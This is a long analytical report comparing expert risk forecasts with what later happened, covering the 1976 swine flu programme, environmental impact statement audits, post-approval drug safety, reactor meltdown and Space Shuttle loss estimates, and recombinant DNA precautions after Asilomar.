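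The agency's term "false negative" also differs from "missed alarm". It covers cases where early warnings existed and governments did nothing. The same case can be a hit for the scientists who raised the alarm and a missed alarm for the experts who dismissed it. Many of the agency's cases are therefore failures to listen to a correct forecast.

### Swine flu, 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus of 1918–19, which had killed 40 to 50 million people.

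Hansen and Tickner explain that experts had several reasons to expect an epidemic the following winter. New strains typically appeared in a few people late in one flu season and spread widely in the next. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an eleven-year cycle, although eleven years after 1968 would be 1979. Another theory was that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years. Every previous new strain had also caused a major epidemic.

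The Center for Disease Control's vaccine advisers met in March with little new information about Fort Dix. Most wanted to vaccinate the whole population as soon as possible. One member, wary of injecting foreign material into 200 million people, suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes contain no real discussion of this idea. By one account, the agency's director, David Sencer, talked it over with a few members during a break and rejected it because people would fall ill and die while the doses were on their way to clinics.

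That fear had a precedent in 1957, when doctors and nurses had given only about a quarter of the available doses before massive outbreaks began. Sencer wrote a memorandum with four options, ranging from leaving everything to the drug companies to a full government programme. Stockpiling was not among them. He recommended that the federal government buy 200 million doses and let the states plan the vaccinations.

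The vaccination programme cost $135 million. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 people and cost the country an estimated $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 and cost an estimated $3.9 billion. On these figures, the programme was worth its price if the chance of a similar pandemic was above 2 to 3.5%, assuming vaccination would have prevented all the damage. A sceptic who thought an epidemic unlikely could still have supported the vaccine. But the calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, so it is little help in deciding whether to vaccinate at once or store the doses and wait. That decision depended on how fast the states could deliver them.

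President Ford announced the programme on 24 March, after leading flu experts voted for it unanimously. Many of the scientists he consulted felt he had already decided. Ford later explained, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

Evidence against a severe epidemic arrived before the vaccinations began. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. The researchers concluded that the virus was not especially contagious and that mass vaccination was unnecessary. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Six volunteers are too few to rule out a dangerous virus, but the results were a reason to reconsider stockpiling. Officials went ahead with the programme, which Sencer said they had reconsidered several times, including after the field trials.

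About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when reports came in of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. By mid-December the Center for Disease Control knew of 107 cases, including six deaths. The disease struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people, and the agency suspended the programme. At those rates, the syndrome would have affected 200 to 400 of the 40 million vaccinated people, fewer than 40 of whom would have had it anyway.

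Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Vaccination cannot explain this, because four fifths of Americans and most people elsewhere were unvaccinated. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and the states another $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and compensation and legal costs probably added another $100 million.

The experts' main arguments treated an epidemic as the normal result of a new strain, not as a remote chance, so they overstated its likelihood. But Hansen and Tickner think it isn't obvious, even with hindsight, that Ford made a bad decision, given how many people a virus like that of 1918 could have killed. Vaccinating people before the virus had spread is harder to defend than making the vaccine, since the injections caused nearly all the physical harm and waiting would have avoided it.

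### Audits of environmental impact statements

Environmental impact statements allow a better estimate of expert error because they include unremarkable forecasts. Since 1970 American federal agencies have had to publish the expected effects of their major projects, and in the first decade they wrote 10,475 statements. Each contains many predictions, including some that nothing bad will happen.

In the 1980s a team of American researchers drew a random sample of 150 statements filed between 1974 and 1978, and from these picked 29 projects to investigate, including dams, roads, power stations and housing estates. The second selection was not fully random, because the team wanted finished projects close enough together to visit. The statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts included numbers, and 11% predicted no impact.

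The auditors checked 239 impacts against official records, documents and 120 interviews. They rated 69 forecasts (29%) as close to what happened or arguably accurate. Another 64 (27%) fitted the facts only because they were vague. For example, the statement for a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, predicted that local schools had room for the extra pupils, which was compatible with almost any enrolment figure. Only 15 forecasts (6%) flatly contradicted events, but the auditors placed 85 (36%) in the lower two of their four accuracy ranks.

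The forecasts overstated the size of impacts more often than they understated it. Twenty-five impacts were smaller than forecast and ten were larger, while 18 predicted impacts never showed up clearly in the data. Many of these were economic, and some were promised benefits. In Massachusetts, for example, army engineers deepened a harbour so that larger tankers could use it, but fewer large tankers came because the power station that had received them closed. Overstating a benefit makes a project look better than it is, so not all of these errors were excessive caution.

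Missed harms were rare in the audit. The team found one adverse impact that nobody had anticipated and four that the statements had badly understated. The Environmental Protection Agency had correctly predicted one of those four, but the Army Corps of Engineers flatly denied the prediction. The 15 contradicted forecasts also include misses. A 1977 statement for a housing estate in Virginia ruled out any chance that bullets from a nearby police firing range would overshoot, but stray bullets hit several houses in 1983.

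The low number of missed harms may partly reflect a lack of measurements. The team obtained figures over time for 89 impacts, of which 42 were economic and only nine were biological. Interviewers who came years later could easily have missed ecological damage that no agency had monitored. Forecasts about controversial impacts had the lowest average accuracy of any group, which matters because people are most likely to consult experts about those impacts.

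Audits in other countries give different shares. R. C. Buckley's 1991 review of 181 Australian statements found the predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. That figure does not distinguish predictions that were too high from those that were too low. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* covers 865 predictions from 28 British projects. Only 488 could be checked, of which 79% were accurate or nearly so and 21% were inaccurate. As shares of all 865 predictions, 44% were roughly right, 12% were wrong and 44% could not be checked.

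### Safety problems after drug approval

A drug approval is also a forecast, because the regulator judges that the drug's benefits outweigh the risks described on its label. If a serious new risk emerges later, the label understated the danger. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed every new drug that the Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010, looking for withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American label) and safety communications from the agency.

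Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one such event during a median follow-up of 11.7 years, according to the 2017 abstract that katheride reprints in *Hot Topics*, a medical library's blog. The events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval. The regulator thus missed or understated a notable risk in about a third of the drugs, but only 1.4% had a problem serious enough to be taken off the market.

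The main cause is probably that the trials are small and short. The Hospitalist reports that most of the trials that decide an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of producing no cases. That chance rises to about 99% for a reaction as rare as Guillain-Barré syndrome after the swine flu vaccine.

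Haste in approving drugs may also matter. Downing and colleagues found about twice the rate of safety events among drugs approved close to the agency's legal deadline, and among those given accelerated approval, a quicker route that accepts less complete evidence. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, perhaps because easy cases get shorter reviews.

Other counts are lower or higher, largely because they define a safety problem differently. *How safe are new drugs?* counts only withdrawals. Of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009, 22 left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later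 safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%). Most of these were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals together affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%).

All the errors in these drug studies are in the same direction because when regulators reject a safe drug, nobody takes it and the mistake usually stays hidden. The harm from a dangerous drug can come to light once it is approved and patients take it. The studies therefore give a good estimate of how often an approval was too optimistic, but they can't show how often a rejection was a false alarm.

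### Verdicts

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Precautions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flu experts, 1976 | Swine flu would return as a major epidemic the next winter | It did not reappear anywhere that winter | 40 million Americans vaccinated | Event: too high. Ability and size: cannot be scored, though small tests suggested a mild virus |
| US Department of Agriculture, 1971 | Corn blight would return and destroy much of the harvest | It returned but did far less damage | Extra planting, which could not stop the disease | Event: about right. Size: too high |
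| Food and Drug Administration, 1968 | Irradiated food might harm consumers | Later reviews found it safe to eat | Permission withdrawn; no new approvals until the 1980s | Ability: too high. Event and size: no claim |
| Wakefield and colleagues, 1998 | The MMR vaccine might be linked to autism | Large studies found no link | None by regulators; some parents refused the vaccine | Ability: too high. Event and size: no separate claim |
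| US federal agencies, 1974–1978 | 239 audited impacts of 29 projects | 29% of forecasts close or arguably accurate, 27% too vague to fail, 36% in the lower two ranks | Agencies mostly carried out the protective measures they had promised | Mixed; errors of size more often too high than too low |
| Food and Drug Administration, 2001–2010 | The benefits of 222 new drugs outweighed the risks on their labels | 71 drugs had a later safety event; regulators or makers withdrew three | New warnings and withdrawals | Size of risk: too low for 32%. Refusals: cannot be scored |

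## Reactor meltdowns and Space Shuttle losses

Unlike most experts in the earlier cases, nuclear engineers and NASA officials gave probabilities, and reactors and Space Shuttles have since run long enough to test those estimates. The most important reactor accident is a core melt. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after shutdown, and it melts if every cooling system fails.

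In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

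### Calculating an accident that had not happened

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, was the first full attempt to calculate the chance of a core melt. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. They analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 water-cooled reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980.

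The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts from the breakdown of one safety system and works backwards to the pump failures, valve failures and human mistakes that could cause it. The team based the rate for each of these on experience, or on judgement where there was no experience.

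One sequence at Surry began with a power cut. The plant could expect to lose its outside electricity 0.2 times a year. The backup water supply would then fail with a probability of 0.00015, and there was a 0.2 chance that nobody would restore the power within about an hour:

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, or 6 core melts per million reactor-years

The team added up all the sequences and got about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. It put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five either way, which for core melts would mean a range from one per 100,000 reactor-years to one per 4,000.

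Multiplying probabilities in this way works only if the failures are independent or the analysts have allowed for the links between them, which they sometimes did with little more than a guess. If an earthquake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling each of two safety systems, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million when the failures are independent and 1 in 1,000 when the systems always fail together. Rasmussen's team had no data to choose between these two figures, so it used their geometric midpoint, about 3 in 100,000, give or take a factor of 30.

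After complaints from Congress, the regulator appointed a review panel that included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study's method sound but could not tell whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain only that the error bands were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much. The study had treated common causes of failure poorly, and some of its statistical methods were wrong. But it had also adopted many of the regulator's cautious assumptions and given operators almost no credit for improvising. When a fire damaged more than 1,600 cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, operators made emergency repairs and shut the reactor down safely.

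The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

Rasmussen's team had not identified that sequence, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges in its history of the study. But the team had found that small leaks were more dangerous than most engineers thought, and the accident began with a small leak. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's priorities did not adequately reflect the study's findings about small leaks and human error.

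### Five melted cores

Five large commercial power reactors have suffered core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. This count excludes partial fuel melts in early or experimental designs, such as the Fermi 1 breeder reactor near Detroit in 1966. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts roughly 20,000 reactor-years of power reactor operation worldwide, about 5,000 of them in the United States.

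The Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k rare, independent events as λᵏe^(−λ) ÷ k!, where λ is the expected number. The table applies it to the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000.

| Record | Reactor-years | Expected melts | Observed | Observed rate | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| World, counting accidents | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
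| World, counting cores | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

The American rate is four times the forecast, but one event is very weak evidence, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900. The timing looks worse for the forecast. Rasmussen's team warned against applying its results to more than 100 plants or beyond five to ten years. Even for 100 plants running for ten years, the forecast implied only a 4.9% chance of a core melt, and the Three Mile Island accident happened within four years.

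The 0.4% in the last row is misleading, because the three Fukushima melts were not independent. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment. The Surry calculation multiplies three separate numbers for the power cut, the failure of the backup and the delay in restoring power, but at Fukushima a single earthquake and its tsunami caused all three. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission study had rated tidal waves a negligible risk because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. That judgement was about American plants, where no tsunami has tested it.

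Later estimates based on operating experience differ widely. On the Lewis panel's advice, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to examine "precursors", faults that could have led to a core melt if more had gone wrong. Analysts screened 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 significant events, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. The Commission summarised the resulting estimate as 1.7 to 4.5 core melts per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times Rasmussen's figure.

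The precursor estimate was controversial from the start. It counted Three Mile Island as a certain core melt, and one melt in the roughly 400 reactor-years of that decade contributes about 2.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. If even the lower figure had persisted, the United States would have had eight or nine core melts by now. Either the estimate was too high or the plants became much safer.

From the industry's side, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that Rasmussen's average was most likely 12 times too high. If so, the chance of any American core melt to date was only about 2%. In 2012 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany divided 14,500 reactor-years by four melts, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, to get a rate of about one melt per 3,600 reactor-years. They counted the three Fukushima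 melts as separate pieces of evidence.

The plants have also changed since 1975. About fifteen years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission re-estimated the risk at Surry and Peach Bottom and got lower median estimates for both, although the old and new ranges overlap. By then, Surry had linked the emergency pumps and water tanks of its two reactors so each could supply the other. Analysts had also found a weakness in the coolant pump seals that made small leaks ten times as likely as they had thought. The long American run without another meltdown therefore reflects later repairs and training as well as the original risk.

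### Deaths and costs

Rasmussen's team expected most core melts to cause no early deaths. It estimated that 1 in 170 melts would cause more than ten, and its worst case was 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year. The four melts in water-cooled reactors of the general type it studied have caused no known early deaths from radiation. The World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, an industry account, reports that nobody was injured in that accident. This record fits the forecast but is little evidence about the worst cases, because the forecast implied a 98% chance that none of four melts would cause more than ten early deaths.

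The study may well have overestimated releases of radioactive material. An industry programme concluded in 1984 that releases would probably be much smaller than earlier studies had calculated, though the industry was trying to prevent new rules at the time. Chernobyl is not a fair test of the study, because its reactor was a Soviet design without the strong containment building of an American plant. That accident killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and estimates of the eventual cancer deaths start in the thousands.

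At Fukushima, the evacuation did more harm to health than the radiation. Japanese officials attribute more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture, many among elderly evacuees, to the hardships that followed the disaster. Rasmussen's team had counted evacuation as a financial cost and as protection against radiation, but not as a cause of death.

The forecast of financial damage was too low. Rasmussen's team expected 99% of core melts to cost less than $4 billion outside the plant, or about $18 billion in 2016 money. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and waste storage for the Fukushima accident would cost about $120 billion, or about $40 billion for each melted core. The total is about twice the study's worst case for a single reactor. The low death toll alone therefore doesn't show that caution about nuclear power was a false alarm, because the financial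 damage also counts.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles. *Challenger* broke up just after launch in January 1986, and *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003. All fourteen astronauts aboard died.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

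The Space Shuttle programme had two losses in 135 flights, a rate of 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. However, Feynman interviewed engineers after the *Challenger* accident, so hindsight may have influenced some of them. A stricter test uses only the 110 flights after *Challenger*'s loss, which included one more loss. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was 67% at the engineers' estimate and about 0.1% at the managers' estimate.

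The managers did not base their number on the record of rocket flights. The official responsible for range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. He thought careful inspection and selection of parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

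He also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle, but that does not prove the managers right. Even if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 26% chance of no such loss in 135 flights.

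Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA used what it had since learned to recalculate the risk of its early flights, and got about 1 in 10 per flight, compared with roughly 1 in 90 for the last missions. By that estimate, even the engineers had been too optimistic about the early Shuttle. But the new figure may be somewhat too high, since at 1 in 10 the chance of 24 safe flights before *Challenger* was only 8%.

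### What the forecasters left out

Rasmussen's team included human error, mostly as a failure to do the right thing at the right time. It is much harder to list the ways trained people might misunderstand a situation and actively make it worse, as they did at Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the industry, objects that risk studies also assume plants obey every safety rule, although plants reported more than a thousand violations a year.

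A fault tree does not account for the pressure to keep flying. On earlier Shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The rings were not supposed to erode, but because the gas had eaten only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Each safe return made the erosion easier to accept, until a joint failed on *Challenger*.

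The forecasters' own stake in the technology probably explains a good deal of the error at NASA. Managers who had to defend a launch schedule estimated an engine risk more than 300 times lower than the Marshall engineers who reported to them did. The engine maker's staff, though also engineers, were far more confident than the independent consultant.

The reactor case is less clear. Some officials wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, according to another history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Yet Rasmussen's team reported a higher accident frequency than most people in the field had expected, and the Lewis panel could not show that the team's calculations were biased in one direction. The bias is easier to see in the executive summary, which compared the risk of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people to that of a meteorite doing so and gave too little warning about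 the uncertainty. Opponents of nuclear power also had a stake. Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis panel, recalled that these opponents had expected every core melt to contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

Part of the difference may be that Rasmussen's team published its calculations. Reviewers complained that the report was hard to follow, but they could still find its weak assumptions. NASA's managers offered no calculation that anyone could correct.

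### Verdicts

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Precautions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's team, 1975 | One core melt per 20,000 reactor-years in US water-cooled reactors; small leaks are a major cause | One melt in about 5,000 US reactor-years, after a small leak | Changes to plants, training and rules, mostly after 1979 | Ability: about right. Event: cannot be scored on one melt, though the estimate looks low |
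| Rasmussen's team, 1975 | Most melts kill nobody quickly; 99% cost less than $4 billion off site | No known early radiation deaths from four water-cooled melts; Fukushima cost about $120 billion off site | Containment buildings and evacuation | Size: about right for early deaths in a typical melt, too low for cost. Worst cases: cannot be scored |
| NASA management, mid-1980s | One Shuttle loss per 100,000 flights | Two losses in 135 flights | Redesigned booster joints after 1986; foam repairs and inspections after 2003 | Event: too low |
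| NASA engineers, reported in 1986 | Roughly one loss per 100 flights | One loss in the 110 flights after *Challenger* | The same | Event: about right, possibly too low for the early flights |

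## Genetic engineering after 1974

The molecular biologists who raised an alarm about their own work in 1974 had almost no data for calculating its risks, whereas reactor engineers could look up how often pumps and valves fail. The biologists had just learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different species. They used an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs, leaving "sticky" ends that will join any other fragment with matching ends. This let them insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. They then put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common gut bacterium, which copied the foreign gene every time it divided. By mid-1974 they had done this with DNA from frogs and fruit flies.

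### The warning and the pause

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids. The eleven signatories, who included two inventors of the technique, worried that altered DNA might spread through human or animal populations and perhaps increase the incidence of cancer. They thought it could spread because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

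The letter made a hedged ability claim. It gave no probabilities and described the concern as based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all observed the pause, which was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

The pause ended seven months later, in February 1975, when about 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that most attendees were more excited than worried about the research, even though danger was the reason for the meeting.

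*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. It acknowledged that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive".

| Level | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
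| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray | Harmless genes from frogs or insects |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria | DNA from mammals or animal viruses |
| High | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Some genes that could make a microbe more harmful |
| Deferred | No work in the laboratories of the time | DNA from highly dangerous microbes; toxin genes |

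The new safeguard was to use weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, even if somebody spilled them. The participants expected such strains to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They also agreed that the rules should be strictest at the start and change with the evidence, which might show that many of the hazards were smaller or less likely than they suspected.

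The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976. It called the laboratory levels P1 to P4 and graded the bacteria separately, from EK1 to EK3. EK2 required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to perpetuate the foreign DNA outside the laboratory.

### Testing the fear

The feared harm could occur only if bacteria escaped the laboratory, they or other bacteria that received their plasmids survived in a person, and the foreign DNA then caused damage. Researchers could test each step separately.

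Most laboratories used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that biologists had been growing in culture since the 1920s. In 1975 two British groups had volunteers swallow large numbers of K-12 bacteria and then looked for them in the volunteers' faeces. The bacteria disappeared within about a week and rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. The tests involved only a handful of volunteers, so they could not rule out that K-12 would settle in the gut of an occasional person.

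Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama developed a much weaker strain, χ1776, which is killed by bile and needs a nutrient that the gut hardly provides. Wells, Johnson and Kan described a severe test of it in *Inability of debilitated Escherichia coli χ1776 to colonise germ-free rodents*. They gave the strain to rats and mice that had no gut bacteria to compete with it. Every attempt to colonise the animals failed, and they could grow no live χ1776 from faeces or tissue for up to two months afterwards.

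The polyoma experiments tested the last step, damage by the foreign DNA. Polyoma virus infects mice very easily, and an infected mouse makes antibodies that a blood test can detect. A team at the National Institutes of Health put the virus's complete DNA into χ1776 and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for this, and the team could not start until 1978, when a federal judge rejected a local resident's attempt to stop the work.

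None of the mice that received the live bacteria became infected. Some mice became infected when the researchers injected them with purified DNA or bacterial viruses carrying two copies of the polyoma genome end to end, although both were far less infectious than polyoma virus itself. Some biologists objected that the result was less reassuring than the headlines suggested, since bacterial viruses cannot normally cause any infection in mice.

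*Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* (August 1979) reported that polyoma DNA cut by enzymes within the gene for one viral protein caused markedly more tumours in newborn hamsters than intact DNA did. A fragment of a virus can therefore be more dangerous than the whole, which few people had expected. But the hamsters were injected with naked DNA, so the finding does not show that bacteria could deliver the DNA.

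### Loosening the rules

By early 1978 researchers had done more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA and seen no sign of harm. This was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if each investigation had carried a 1.2% risk of visible harm, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none in 250. The opinion of specialists in infectious disease was probably stronger evidence. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, they largely agreed that a piece of foreign DNA would not turn E. coli K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic, because causing disease takes many genes working together. Few of the 1974 signatories, who were experts in DNA, had studied how infections spread.

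The signatories were changing their minds too. Berg wanted to announce publicly that the fears had been exaggerated, and Nathans (1978), another signatory, wrote to him that February that the time was right. Congress was meanwhile considering bills to control the research, none of which passed. Sullivan pointed out in *Legislative the Laboratories* that the bills were advancing just as several of the people who had first raised the alarm became convinced that the work was safe.

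The National Institutes of Health made the first major revision to its guidelines in December 1978, a few months before the main polyoma results were published. It exempted many experiments, lowered the containment level for most work with K-12, and let local committees approve projects. Further revisions followed about every three months. In January 1980 the agency moved most K-12 experiments to the lowest containment level, and in 1981 it exempted most of them from the guidelines.

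### False alarm or cheap insurance

Relaxing the guidelines made it possible to see what happened without strict containment, a comparison that is missing from many cases of prevented harm. Since the early 1980s, thousands of laboratories have put foreign genes into the K-12 strain of E. coli on open benches, and no known outbreak or cluster of cancers has resulted. The strict containment required in 1976 was almost certainly unnecessary for these experiments, which were most of those the guidelines covered.

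The precautions also hindered research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a military research site in England, to find a suitable laboratory. Berg complained that reviews delayed experiments for months and that some American scientists were moving abroad. Similar objections predated the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who argued at an earlier Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. He thought scientists who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

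The pause can be defended as insurance, because nobody in 1974 could have known what the later evidence showed. Berg took this view in 1978. He said the signatories would not have called for a pause if they had had that evidence, but he could not see how they could have acted differently given what they knew at the time. The pause on most experiments was short, and the rules that replaced it were guidelines that an agency could amend. Saccharin, by contrast, stayed under official suspicion for 23 years. The precautions were a greater burden on research on tumour viruses, where the containment rules also delayed the polyoma test that helped to justify relaxing them.

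Assessments from around Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary identify costs and benefits that scientists in the 1970s hardly discussed. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation around Boston enabled the commercial biotechnology industry to operate there. The area now has the world's densest cluster of such companies, so the rules did not drive the industry away, though Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies in any case. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the example Asilomar set of scientists governing themselves protected their autonomy for a while but eventually bred distrust.

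Work with toxin genes and dangerous microbes never moved to the open bench, so we don't know how the experiments that most worried the Asilomar participants would have gone without containment. Even the K-12 record reflects some precaution, because the standard laboratory plasmids of the last few decades cannot transfer themselves between bacteria. The conference also dealt only with accidents. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) pairs it with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty between governments that took effect a month later.

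The 1974 letter's fear about resistance genes has a factual basis, because these genes can spread between species on plasmids and cause serious trouble. The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988) describes a plasmid that made the gonorrhoea bacterium resistant to penicillin and turned up in *E. coli* as well. Heavy use of antibiotics drove its spread, and no gene-splicing laboratory was involved. The letter's other fear, that *E. coli* carrying tumour virus DNA would spread cancer, has no comparable support.

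The 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner examined do not include the 1974 pause. Their closest entry is genetically modified organisms, which they classed as undecided, along with the alleged danger of insect-resistant maize to monarch butterflies. Recombinant DNA in E. coli K-12 is more plausibly a false positive than either. Adding it would raise their count of false positives only from 4 in 88 to 5 in 89.

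### Engineered organisms outdoors

Containment does not help when an experiment is meant to release the organism. By May 1988, researchers in five countries had carried out about two dozen field tests, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In one of them, in California in April 1987, a researcher sprayed strawberry plants with "ice-minus" bacteria, which lack a protein that helps frost form. The state required her to wear protective clothing, while reporters and onlookers nearby had coffee and doughnuts.

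The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that there were reasons for caution but "no cause for alarm". It expected that, with adequate review, no small field test in the next several years would cause a widespread or hard-to-control environmental problem. It limited most of its conclusions to small trials and to a period of about five years.

The dispute behind this forecast was about which base rate to use. Some ecologists compared engineered organisms to foreign species. Perhaps 41% of the insect species that became established in the United States between 1640 and 1977 had turned into minor pests. The office thought new crop varieties were a better comparison. A foreign species brings thousands of unfamiliar genes into a habitat, while an engineered plant typically differs from a familiar one by between one and ten, and farmers had long grown varieties that differed by a few genes.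 The 41% figure was also probably too high, because harmless new insects often go unnoticed.

The near-term forecast held up. American regulators approved hundreds of trials over the next five years, and none is known to have caused a problem of that kind. A later trial shows why the limits mattered. In 2003 pollen from about 160 hectares of herbicide-resistant grass in Oregon fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away, and resistant grass has grown wild in the state ever since.

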